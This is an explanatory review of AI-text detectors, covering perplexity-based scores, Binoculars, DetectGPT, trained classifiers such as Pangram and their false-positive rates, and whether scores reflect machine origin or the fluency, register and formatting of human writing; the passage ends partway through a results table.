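# Do AI-text detectors measure machine origin, or fluency and register?

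## What detectors report and what they are meant to measure

An AI-text detector is a program or scoring rule that estimates how likely it is that a piece of writing was produced by a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These tools became widely used soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By July 2023, almost 98% of institutions using Turnitin, a company known for its plagiarism checks, had switched on its AI detection, according to company figures in Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). Use has since spread beyond education. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) applies the commercial detector Pangram to the full text of books and mentions that the publishing platform Substack also uses it. Pangram grew from 2,700 monthly users in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later, according to The Decoder (2026).

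People use detectors to learn whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Detectors analyze only the text's words and formatting, and the features they use (predictable wording, an even style, a formal tone) also vary among human writers. A score might therefore reflect who or what wrote the text, how it is written, or both.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

A detector takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and outputs a single number, the score, according to *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark for detectors. Someone, usually the vendor, picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text whose score falls on one side of it. Which side is flagged is a convention. Of two open detectors, Binoculars gives machine text low scores and flags anything below 0.85, while ImBD flags anything at 0.5 or above, according to *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing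 the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026).

Commercial detectors report more than a single number, and their results are easy to misread. Turnitin's percentage is the share of a document's long-form prose that its model classifies as AI-generated, according to its guide for instructors, *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*. A result of 40% means that the model classified two fifths of that prose as AI-generated, not that there is a 40% chance the student used AI. The tool needs at least 300 words, and it replaces any result from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false alarms are more common in that range. GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* describes its output as one of three classes (human, mixed or AI), with a probability for each and a confidence level. Pangram divides a document into segments and reports what fraction is AI-generated,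 AI-assisted and human.

Users have to decide which of these outputs count as a flag, and that choice can greatly affect the rate of false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) includes a test of GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labeled these essays "AI", but the false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts.

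### What a false flag costs

In November 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York handed in a history essay he had written with help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin scored it 100% AI. He received a zero and an order to attend a plagiarism workshop, and his family learned that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. In January 2026 Marber (2026), the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the university's finding. The professor had undermined the charge by later encouraging the student to contest it, the university had ignored the other two detectors' results, and the official who made the decision also handled the appeal. The court did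 not rule on who wrote the essay, although CBS News reported the decision as a finding that the student had not used AI.

A plagiarism report shows the suspect passage next to its source, so anyone can compare them. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* points out that the AI score offers no such comparison. Under the arrangement described in the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, students can't see the percentage or the highlighted text. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, says that a false accusation does far more harm than a missed machine text, and that authors find it very hard to prove they wrote their own work.

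Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a university checks many pieces of work. Washington State University ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) calculates that a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 1,485 wrongly flagged pieces. This is the maximum at that rate, because it assumes students wrote all the assessments. Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearings on AI misuse between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector result. The university cancelled its use of the detector in February 2026. The University of Waterloo in Canada had done the same in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias against non-native speakers among its reasons (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). Turnitin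 tells instructors not to act against a student on the score alone.

### Origin, fluency and register

The origin of a text is who or what produced it. If a person types "The meeting is at noon" and a model generates the same five words, the two texts have different origins. Kirichenko stresses that origin belongs to the process of production. A detector can only infer it from traits that tend to go with it, and that tendency may be strong in one collection of texts and weak in another.

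Fluency is how smooth, correct and expected the wording is to readers of the language. "She has lived here since 2010" is more fluent than "She is living here since 2010", though both are clear. Register is the variety of language that suits a situation. "The tenant shall vacate the premises by 1 May" suits a lease, and "can you be out by the 1st?" suits a chat. A native speaker could write either, so two texts can differ in register without differing in fluency.

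Neither fluency nor register shows whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A chemist might draft an abstract in her second language and pay an editor to correct it, producing polished, formal prose without a machine. Such editing is common. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, analysed 135,389 documents from one editing service alone, comprising the original and edited versions of each. The service forbids its editors to use AI for rewriting. A chatbot can also write informal, misspelt text if asked for a careless text message, such as "runing late sry, save me a seat".

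Origin is harder to define when people and models share the work. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from its prose. Either can come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. Most detectors assess only the prose. Some test collections label a human text as AI prose after any editing by a model, while Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain amount. A detector and a test collection may therefore disagree about a lightly edited essay because they define the label differently, without either being wrong. Texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model avoid this problem, so they are the cleanest material for testing a detector.

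### Error rates and AUROC

A detector can mistake human writing for AI text or AI text for human writing, and the table below shows counts of both errors. It uses data that Liang and colleagues assembled in 2023, partly from essays by learners of English. *Are GPT detectors fair?*, a statistical software tutorial from tidymodels, tabulates the results from several detectors of that time.

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human | Total |
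| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | 449 | 2,019 | 2,468 |
| AI-written | 1,158 | 2,559 | 3,717 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, here 449 out of 2,468, or 18%. The false negative rate is the share of machine texts that it fails to flag, here 2,559 out of 3,717, or 69%. The best current detectors do far better. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at the company that makes Pangram, report that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught about 97% of fully AI-generated ones.

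The false positive rate depends on the detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) treats flags on web pages from a control period as errors. Of 20,100 pages from that period, an open detector flagged 1,593 and Pangram 4 flagged 2, neither of which the open detector had flagged.

The false positive rate also differs from the chance that a flagged text is human. In the "flagged" column of the table, 449 of 1,607 flags, or 28%, fell on human work. That share depends on how many of the texts checked are machine-written. Suppose that a model wrote 10 of 1,000 essays, and that a detector catches all 10 while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will produce about ten correct flags and ten false ones, so an accused student is about as likely to be innocent as guilty. GPTZero tells users that a 90% class probability means its prediction is right 90% of the time "on similar documents",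 so the figure may not hold for a set of documents with a different share of machine text.

Both error rates move with the threshold. A stricter one spares more human writers and misses more machine text. To compare detectors fairly, Dugan and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it would flag 5% of human texts, and then counted how much machine text it caught. (One detector, ZeroGPT, could not get its false positive rate below 16.9%.)

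The other common solution is to report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in five of the six machine–human pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

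A detector with a high AUROC can still misclassify many texts at the threshold in use. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram 3.2 almost always scored rewrites higher than originals (AUROC 0.98). At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged no originals but missed 36% of the rewrites.

### Accuracy, fairness and validity

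The question is whether a detector's score still varies with fluency, register or the writer's group among texts of the same known origin. If the score responds to origin alone, its variation among human-written texts should be unrelated to fluency, register or the writer's first language.

The condition "of known origin" is easy to overlook. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of the 2013–15 abstracts and 14.9% of a comparable set from 2023 to 2025. Either the detector wrongly flags some recent academic prose or some of the recent authors used AI, and we cannot tell which from the scores. They also found that scores rise with the density of academic vocabulary (correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35), but they acknowledge that this calculation pools original abstracts with AI rewrites. If models favour such vocabulary, the correlation could appear even with a detector that responds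 only to origin.

People often confuse three claims about a detector: that it is accurate, that it is fair between groups, and that it is a valid measure of origin. A detector is accurate if its verdicts match the true origin of most texts in some collection. Fairness has several competing definitions, but the one that matters most for accusations is that human writers in different groups face the same false positive rate. A detector is a valid measure of origin if its scores differ because origins differ, rather than because of a confound, meaning some other trait that happened to accompany origin in the test data.

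High accuracy on a test collection does not show that a detector measures machine origin or that it will work elsewhere. If a collection contained 1,000 chat messages written by people and 1,000 formal essays written by a model, the rule "flag anything formal" would classify every text correctly, with an AUROC of 1, even though it measures register. At a university, the same rule would flag every law student who writes formally and miss any chatbot text written in a casual style.

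Real test collections can have the same defect. Kirichenko built a set of 1,882 Russian documents and tried to predict whether each was written by a human or a machine using only its source, not its text. The median AUROC was 1.0000. The human and machine texts had come from different sources, so a detector that picked up any trace of the source, such as a formatting habit, could have scored perfectly. Such a detector can fail on other data. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that models with near-record benchmark scores failed on new subject areas and new text generators.

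A low overall false positive rate limits how unfair a detector can be to any one group. The overall rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the human texts, so a group that supplies 1% of those texts can have a rate up to a hundred times the overall one. With an overall rate of 1%, the detector could be flagging every text from that group, while an overall rate of 0.01% means the group's rate cannot exceed 1%. This limit holds only for groups that the test collection includes, and Desai and colleagues counted false positives only on English documents. It also applies only to flags, so scores below the threshold could still vary with style.

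### The main kinds of detector

The answer may differ between detection methods. Some detectors compute how predictable the words are to a language model and flag text that is too predictable. Trained classifiers such as Pangram learn from labelled examples which features separate human from machine writing. General-purpose models can also detect AI text when given only an instruction to judge it, and Desai and colleagues found the newest ones about as accurate as Pangram. Some people who use AI heavily have become good at recognising its prose. Unlike these methods, watermark detection relies on a statistical pattern that the generator adds to its own output and a matching test that checks for it later.

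Detection methods can give very different results on the same texts. Park and colleagues ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors based on simple word statistics flagged practically all of them. Binoculars, which compares predictability across two language models, flagged almost none, and three trained classifiers flagged 17%, 88% and 93%. The detectors ran with their default settings, so a rate near 100% may result as much from a threshold suited to another kind of text as from anything in the manuscripts.

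## Scores computed from how predictable the words are

Detectors that measure predictability, such as Binoculars, run a text through an existing language model and compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Researchers call most of them zero-shot detectors because they need no labelled examples. They rely on the idea that a language model picks words it rates as probable, so its text should look predictable to a similar model, whereas people choose words to say what they mean. But people also write predictable text, and the detectors differ mainly in how they try to discount predictability that comes from topic or genre.

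### From words to perplexity

Given the beginning of a text, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A detector goes through the text one token at a time and looks up the probability of the token that actually follows. It takes the negative logarithm of each probability, called the surprisal, which is zero for a certain token and large for an unlikely one. Then it averages:

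average surprisal = −(1/N) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(w_N)]

N is the number of tokens, and p(wᵢ) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to this average, so the average is also called log-perplexity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the words of "She opened the door" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25. Their surprisals are 0.69, 0.92, 0.69 and 1.39. The average is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5, which is roughly as uncertain as choosing between two or three equally likely words each time. If the probabilities for "She pawned the accordion" are 0.5, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.02, the average surprisal is 2.07 and the perplexity is about 8. A detector that flags any text with a perplexity below 5 would flag the sentence about the door, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

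The formula doesn't account for why a word is probable. Language models learn from human writing, so they give high probabilities to correct, idiomatic wording and to the stock phrases of a lease or a lab report. (Whether language learners write more predictably than native speakers has to be measured.) Passages that models have memorised, because they occur many times in the training data, can be even more predictable. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) give log-perplexities of 1.12 for Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" and 3.30 for one of his unreleased songs, which are perplexities of about 3 and 27.

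Perplexity also depends on which model does the scoring. Dugan and colleagues averaged it over their benchmark with two scorers. Under LLaMA 7B, human texts averaged 9.1 and texts from a Cohere model 5.7, as the theory predicts. Under the older GPT-2 XL, the human texts averaged 21.2 and the same Cohere texts 23.7, so by this measure the Cohere texts looked more human-written.

### Ranks and GLTR

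A word's probability depends partly on how many good alternatives it has. After "She opened the", a few nouns share most of the probability, while after "She bought a", it is spread over hundreds, and even the most likely might get only 0.05. Ranks are less sensitive to this because the most probable word has rank 1 even when its probability is low. The log-rank score averages the logarithms of the ranks. If the words of the door sentence rank 1, 2, 1 and 2, the average is 0.35. If those of the accordion sentence rank 1, 6, 1 and 15, it is 1.12.

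GLTR, an early tool for human readers, displays these ranks as colours. Words in the model's top 10 appear in green, the rest of the top 100 in yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 in red and all others in purple. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built it on the assumption that text generators mostly choose words near the top of their own rankings. In their test, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts. A classifier using the ranks reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for one using average probability. The colours raised students' accuracy from 54% to 72%. However, the machine texts included automated newspaper reports on local sports and elections, while the human texts came from children's books, the New York Times and scientific abstracts. Some of the difference in ranks may therefore be due to genre.

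*DetectLLM* (2023) combines the two quantities in a score called LRR, which is average surprisal divided by average log-rank. Machine text tends to score higher, and the door sentence scores 2.7 while the accordion sentence scores 1.8. Using ranks corrects only for how many alternatives a position allows. When a fluent writer picks the usual word, that word still gets rank 1, as can every word in a clause of a legal formula and almost every word in a memorised passage.

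### Why one cut-off fails across genres

A model's output depends on its prompt, which the detector does not have, so machine text can seem unpredictable to the detector. Hans and colleagues call this "the capybara problem". Asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote a passage with a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text. The prompt had made "capybara" and "astrophysics" likely, but a scorer without the prompt assigns them low probability. Conversely, a person who continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" produces text of very low perplexity.

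Genre has the same effect. Suppose the average surprisal is 1.6 for human leases and 1.2 for machine leases, but 3.2 for human poems and 2.6 for machine poems. A cut-off can separate human from machine text well within either genre, but one high enough to catch the machine poems also flags the human leases. Dividing each figure by the human average for its genre gives 1.0 for human text in both genres, 0.75 for machine leases and 0.81 for machine poems, so a single cut-off of 0.9 works for both.

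Raw perplexity can detect machine text very well when the genre stays fixed. Using data from 2023, Hans and colleagues tested it separately on news, stories and student essays, with ChatGPT as the generator and a Falcon model as the scorer, and the AUROC was at least 0.99 each time. In practice, a detector has no table of normal values for every genre and topic, so it has to estimate the baseline from the text itself.

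### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, took the baseline from slightly altered copies of the text. Their program blanks out short spans until about 15% of the words are gone, and a second model fills the gaps. It repeats this about a hundred times and compares the original with the copies:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the text, x̃ stands for the altered copies, and p is the probability under the scoring model. If the original has a log-probability of −200 and the copies average −215, d is 15. (The program then divides d by the standard deviation among the copies.)

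The copies share the original's topic, length and genre, so whatever makes all of them easy or hard to predict cancels out. The difference d therefore measures whether the original's exact wording is more probable than close variants of it. Text from a language model usually is, because it lies near a local peak of the model's probability function, where small changes lower the probability. Changes to human text raise the probability about as often as they lower it. d approximates the curvature of the log-probability function around the text. In the 2023 experiments, which used the generator as the scorer, the average AUROC on news articles was 0.97 with d, compared with 0.83 for raw log-probability.

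Human wording can also lie on a peak. Almost any substitution in "The tenant shall vacate the premises" makes the clause less usual, so a lawyer's own draft can get a high d. The same holds for polished prose in general. In a text with mistakes, a substitution may correct one and raise the probability. Memorised sentences are the extreme case, because the model has learned their exact wording. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) classes DetectGPT's score as an approximate likelihood ratio, a kind of statistic also used to test whether a passage was in a model's training data.

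### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, dropped the rewriting, which made the method about 340 times faster. They leave the text as it is and compare each token with the others that the model could have put in its place:

d(x) = [log p(x) − μ] / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when every token is drawn at random from the model's predictions for its position.

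If a position has three possible words, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected log-probability is −1.03. Choosing the first word adds 0.34 to the numerator, and choosing the third subtracts 0.58. The method also discounts the unpredictability of an open-ended subject. At a position with a hundred equally likely words, each word's log-probability equals the expected value of −4.61, so the choice adds nothing to the numerator, although raw perplexity would count it as a large surprise.

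When one model fills both roles, the numerator is log-likelihood plus entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's predictions. Bao and colleagues measured each part alone on text from five older generators. Log-likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.87 and entropy 0.50, yet the combined score reached 0.99. Entropy apparently carried no information about origin, but accounting for it removed variation between texts that had obscured the difference between human and machine writing.

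The correction removes the difficulty of each position, but not the writer's tendency to choose the most likely word there. A person who keeps picking the conventional word gains a small positive amount each time, which can add up in boilerplate and memorised text. Suppose that at each position the model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and the text always has the more likely one. Each word adds only 0.046, but σ is also small, so d is about 2 after 400 words. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, human texts scored around 0 and machine texts around 3.

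### Binoculars

Binoculars divides instead of subtracting, and it takes its baseline from a second model:

B(x) = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The numerator is the average surprisal of the actual words under a model called Falcon-7B-Instruct. The denominator measures how surprising the predictions of a closely related model, Falcon-7B, would be at the same positions:

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σᵥ qᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

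At each position i, the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where q is the token's probability under Falcon-7B and p is its probability under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The ratio averages about 1 for human texts and is lower for machine texts.

With this correction, the capybara passage had a ratio of 0.73, well under the threshold of 0.901 that Hans and colleagues used, because its expected surprise was also high (about 3.0, against the actual 2.20). The two Dylan songs had ratios of 0.92 and 1.01, nearly equal despite their very different perplexities, and both passed as human. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the ratio detected 95% of ChatGPT news articles, while perplexity alone detected 65%.

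The ratio did not entirely remove the effect of memorisation. Three of eleven famous texts were classified as machine-written: the US Constitution at 0.76, the "I have a dream" speech at 0.81 and a passage from the *Cosmos* series at 0.85. For the Constitution, the actual surprisal (0.67) and the expected surprisal (0.88) were both low, but the actual surprisal was lower. Hans and colleagues consider such results consistent with the score's purpose, which they describe as predicting how likely it is that a similar language model *could* have generated the text. This differs from the probability that a model did generate it.

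Fluency affects the score through the numerator, as it does in Fast-DetectGPT. A writer who keeps choosing the expected word lowers the ratio. Genre can still affect the score, because the division removes its effect completely only if human surprisal is the same multiple of the baseline in every genre. The baseline also reflects some of the style it is meant to correct for. Cross-perplexity doesn't depend on which word the writer chose at a given position, but the model predicts that position from the preceding words, which the same writer chose. On its own, cross-perplexity had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94 in the three genres of the 2023 test.

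### DivEye

An average doesn't show how surprisal varies within a text. Four words that each have a probability of 0.126 have a perplexity of 8 together, the same as "She pawned the accordion". Their surprisal is constant, while in the accordion sentence it ranges from 0.69 to 3.91. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this variation in their detector, DivEye. They hypothesize that people mix routine wording with bursts of unexpected wording and that models write more evenly.

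DivEye computes nine numbers from the sequence of surprisals. Four describe their distribution (mean, variance, skewness and the weight of the extremes), two describe the changes from one token to the next, and three describe how those changes vary. A small classifier built from decision trees learns from labelled texts how to combine the nine numbers, so unlike the other methods, DivEye needs training examples.

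On MAGE, a benchmark with many genres and generators, DivEye had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for Binoculars and 0.70 for Fast-DetectGPT. But DivEye misclassified 26% of the human texts, compared with 6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which missed far more machine text. When Basani and Chen restricted the test to stories, DivEye's error rate on human texts fell to 8% and its AUROC rose to 0.99. Stories may be an easy genre, but the improvement could also mean that differences between genres were still affecting the score.

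One of the nine features is average surprisal, which has all the weaknesses of perplexity. The others count unevenness as a sign of human writing, so a person who writes boilerplate or has a steady style may look like a machine. A memorised passage may too, because its surprisal is low throughout and varies little.

### Results on recent text

The older methods did worse in the newest comparison than in their original tests. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran them on three collections of unedited human and machine texts, called GEN, DetectRL-X and HART. GEN comes from *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a study of 45,000 texts by people and eight language models in five genres. The last two columns of the table show the results on DetectRL-X, with thresholds chosen to flag 5% of human texts in a separate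 part of GEN. CPD is the method Tang and colleagues propose.

| Method | AUROC, GEN | AUROC, DetectRL-X | AUROC, HART | Human texts flagged, DetectRL-X | Machine texts caught, DetectRL-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| LRR | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 24.9% | 49.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 30.2% | 57.1% |
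| CPD | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 7.0% | 70.4% |

The methods with a baseline rank texts better than raw log-likelihood on DetectRL-X and HART, but on GEN none of the four older methods beats guessing. The averages also hide large differences between generators. For text from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.78 and Binoculars 0.86. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.03 and 0.24, so the human texts usually scored as more machine-like than the model's. Both methods fell below 0.5 for five of the eight generators, so the premise that machine text is more predictable than human text did not hold for those five.

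The false positives are more direct evidence of what the scores measure. With the same threshold, Binoculars flagged 3.8% of the human texts in GEN, 6.6% in HART and 30.2% in DetectRL-X. Humans wrote all of these texts, so origin cannot explain the differences. Genre, fluency and the way researchers collected the texts all could, and this comparison can't separate their effects. Log-likelihood's false-positive rate varies less, from 4% to 6% across the three collections, but only because its threshold is so strict that it flags few texts of any kind. Each collection mixes several genres, and a single threshold strict enough to avoid flagging the most predictable human writing misses most machine text.

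Detection also varied by genre in other recent work. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compares a text's perplexity with that of a shuffled version. The ratio of the two separated human from machine text strongly in books (an effect size of 0.72, where 1 is complete separation) but hardly at all in paper abstracts (0.007). In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, zero-shot detectors did best on legal texts and generally worse on literature and news. They could still falsely flag human legal texts if their threshold was set on other kinds of prose.

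CPD scores each word twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the word before it, and records how much the longer context raises the log-probability. If "tenant" has a probability of 0.001 after "the" alone and 0.2 given all the preceding text of a lease, the gain is log 200, or about 5.3. CPD then subtracts the gain expected from the model's own predictions at that position and adds up the differences over the text. A word that is common everywhere gains little from context, so word frequency affects CPD less than it affects perplexity. A tightly connected human text might still score high if its words fit the earlier context better than the model's predictions imply.

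CPD's results are far better than those of the older methods, but Tang and colleagues tuned it on a separate part of GEN, and these comparisons include no tests of it by other groups. Its error rates still vary with the material. The threshold from English GEN flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish and 11.3% in Arabic. They also depend on the scoring model. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct and rescored the same GEN texts, the average score for machine texts barely changed, from 4.57 to 4.62, but the average for human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49 and the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

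## Classifiers trained on labelled text

Developers train a classifier by collecting human and machine texts, labelling each one, and letting an algorithm adjust the classifier until its outputs match the labels. This method requires no assumption about predictability, but the classifier can pick up any difference between the two sets of texts. The sets always differ in origin, and they may also differ in topic, register, length and file formatting.

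### How training works

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, describes each text by a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and converts the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p(machine) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x values are features such as average word length, the w values are their weights, and b is a constant. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For a human text, it is 2.30 if the classifier gives a 90% probability that the text is machine-written, and 0.11 if it gives 10%.

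Suppose the human texts have 1.3 line breaks per 100 characters and the machine texts have none. With b = 3 and a weight of −6 on line breaks, a human text gets z = −4.8 and a machine probability below 1%, while a machine text gets z = 3 and a machine probability of 95%. The penalty is now close to zero, so further training can barely reduce it, even though the classifier only counts line breaks. It would flag a person's essay if someone pasted it in without line breaks.

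Most current classifiers use a neural network instead of hand-picked features. In a typical example, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026, *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*) took RoBERTa, an existing language model, added a final layer that outputs "human" or "machine", and trained the whole network on labelled texts with the same kind of penalty. Such a network can combine cues from wording, grammar and layout that nobody specified in advance, which makes it more accurate but makes it harder to find out which cues it uses.

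### Matched texts and hard negatives

One remedy is to make the human and machine texts used for training as alike as possible in everything except origin. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company does this. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. They then asked models to write counterparts to given human texts, which they call synthetic mirrors, because unmatched machine documents would have differed from the human ones in topic, length and sophistication. For a restaurant review, the prompt requests a review of the same business with the same star rating and length. For an essay, the model first suggests a title for the human version and then writes its own essay under that title. Some prompts include the human text's opening sentences, which makes the style more similar too. Filters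 remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

With randomly chosen pairs, performance levelled off at about 40,000 examples per type of writing, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million examples in total. Emi and Spero think that most texts were too easy to teach the classifier anything more. They therefore look for hard negatives, human texts that the current classifier wrongly flags:

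1. Train a classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it over the large pool of human texts and collect the ones it flags.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these and add both versions to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

Suppose a classifier flags human-written leases as machine-written because they are formal. Adding only those leases to the training data might teach it that leases are always human. Adding a machine-written counterpart, or mirror, for each one puts formal text in both classes. Relying on formality then no longer reduces the training loss, so the classifier has to learn some other difference.

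On human texts kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles, it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. The rate for email also fell, although the company had excluded email from training (the report gives the final rate as 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another). These are the vendor's own figures, and apart from email, the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. But Pangram's false positive rate was also very low in the outside test on web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The company still seems to use the method. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural classifier trained on many kinds of text, and the research group Epoch AI notes that the company reports repeated rounds of hard-negative mining.

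This is probably the best available argument that a classifier can be trained not to rely on register. However, the procedure corrects only mistakes on kinds of writing that are in the pool, and it doesn't correct any effect of formality on scores below the threshold.

### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

In many public test collections, the human and machine texts are matched much less carefully. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten sets of scientific texts from six published collections. The sets contain abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, and all the machine texts were written from scratch rather than edited from human ones.

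They trained a logistic regression on 27 features that don't depend on which words a text contains. The features include text, sentence and word length, the share of distinct words, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits, capitals and line breaks. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for machine and human texts. The F1 score for machine texts combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged, and the score for human texts is calculated the same way. A perfect classifier has a macro-F1 of 1, and one that gives every text the same label has a macro-F1 of 0.333 when the two classes are the same size.

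With the 27 features, macro-F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. It was highest on the three sets of abstracts from arXiv, a repository of research papers, at 0.951 to 0.997. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and a neural classifier trained on each set scored at most 0.868 on those three sets.

The explanation is formatting. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the models' abstracts were unbroken blocks of text. In two of the three sets, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. For one of these sets, from the 2024 detection competition SemEval, the rule "a double space means human" is 99% accurate. The organisers of a later competition, COLING 2025, removed the double-space difference but not the line breaks, which appear in 91% of its human abstracts and 26% of its machine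 ones.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalised the texts, turning line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces and replacing curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain characters. On the three arXiv sets, the macro-F1 of the 27 features fell from 0.951–0.997 to about 0.74. On the other seven sets, it fell by at most 0.027.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy distinguish artefacts of data collection, such as line wrapping, from real differences in style, which they call a legitimate signal. Three other sets of abstracts, two from GPABench2 and one from CHEAT, show differences in style. Formatting alone barely separates the human abstracts from the machine ones in these sets (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), but a classifier that counts words and word pairs scores at least 0.99. The human and machine abstracts also differ in average word length, which reformatting cannot change.

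The differences in average word length are legitimate in the sense that the models did write that way. But average word length also depends on register and varies between human authors. All the machine abstracts in these three sets came from ChatGPT, so the difference may be specific to one model under a few prompts. A person whose word lengths are closer to ChatGPT's would get a higher machine score, even from a classifier trained on clean files.

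Something like this may have happened with the Russian classifier that Kirichenko built from 22 stylistic features. In a test on text from model families left out of its training, it flagged between 4% and 6% of human texts in a formal register, but 1.3% of a group of cleaned-up human texts. These groups are small, since the whole test set had 392 human documents, so 1.3% is at most five texts.

### Reformatting a text without changing its words

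A particular detector may not exploit a flaw in a collection, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested detectors on machine texts before and after reformatting them. They wrapped the lines at lengths typical of the human texts in the same set and added double spaces, curly quotes and dashes as often as they appear in the human texts. A program checked that every letter and digit stayed the same.

Any reformatting might disturb a detector, so they also used a placebo, the same kind of edit but with line lengths and spacing typical of machine texts. Their Artifact Reliance Score is the share of correctly flagged machine texts that switch to "human" after the human-style edit, minus the share that switch after the placebo. If a detector caught 200 machine texts, and 110 switched after the human-style edit and 10 after the placebo, the score would be 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

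This score counts only texts that the detector had already caught. A weak detector may catch mainly those with the most machine-like formatting, which would exaggerate its reliance on formatting. The main measure is therefore the average drop in the machine score across all 500 machine texts in a set, again minus the drop from the placebo. The table shows this measure for three public detectors: one released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers; OpenAI's older detector for GPT-2; and RADAR, which its developers trained against a program that paraphrases machine text to evade detection.

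| Set of texts | AUROC from formatting alone | HC3 detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemEval arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.200 | 0.137 | −0.006 |
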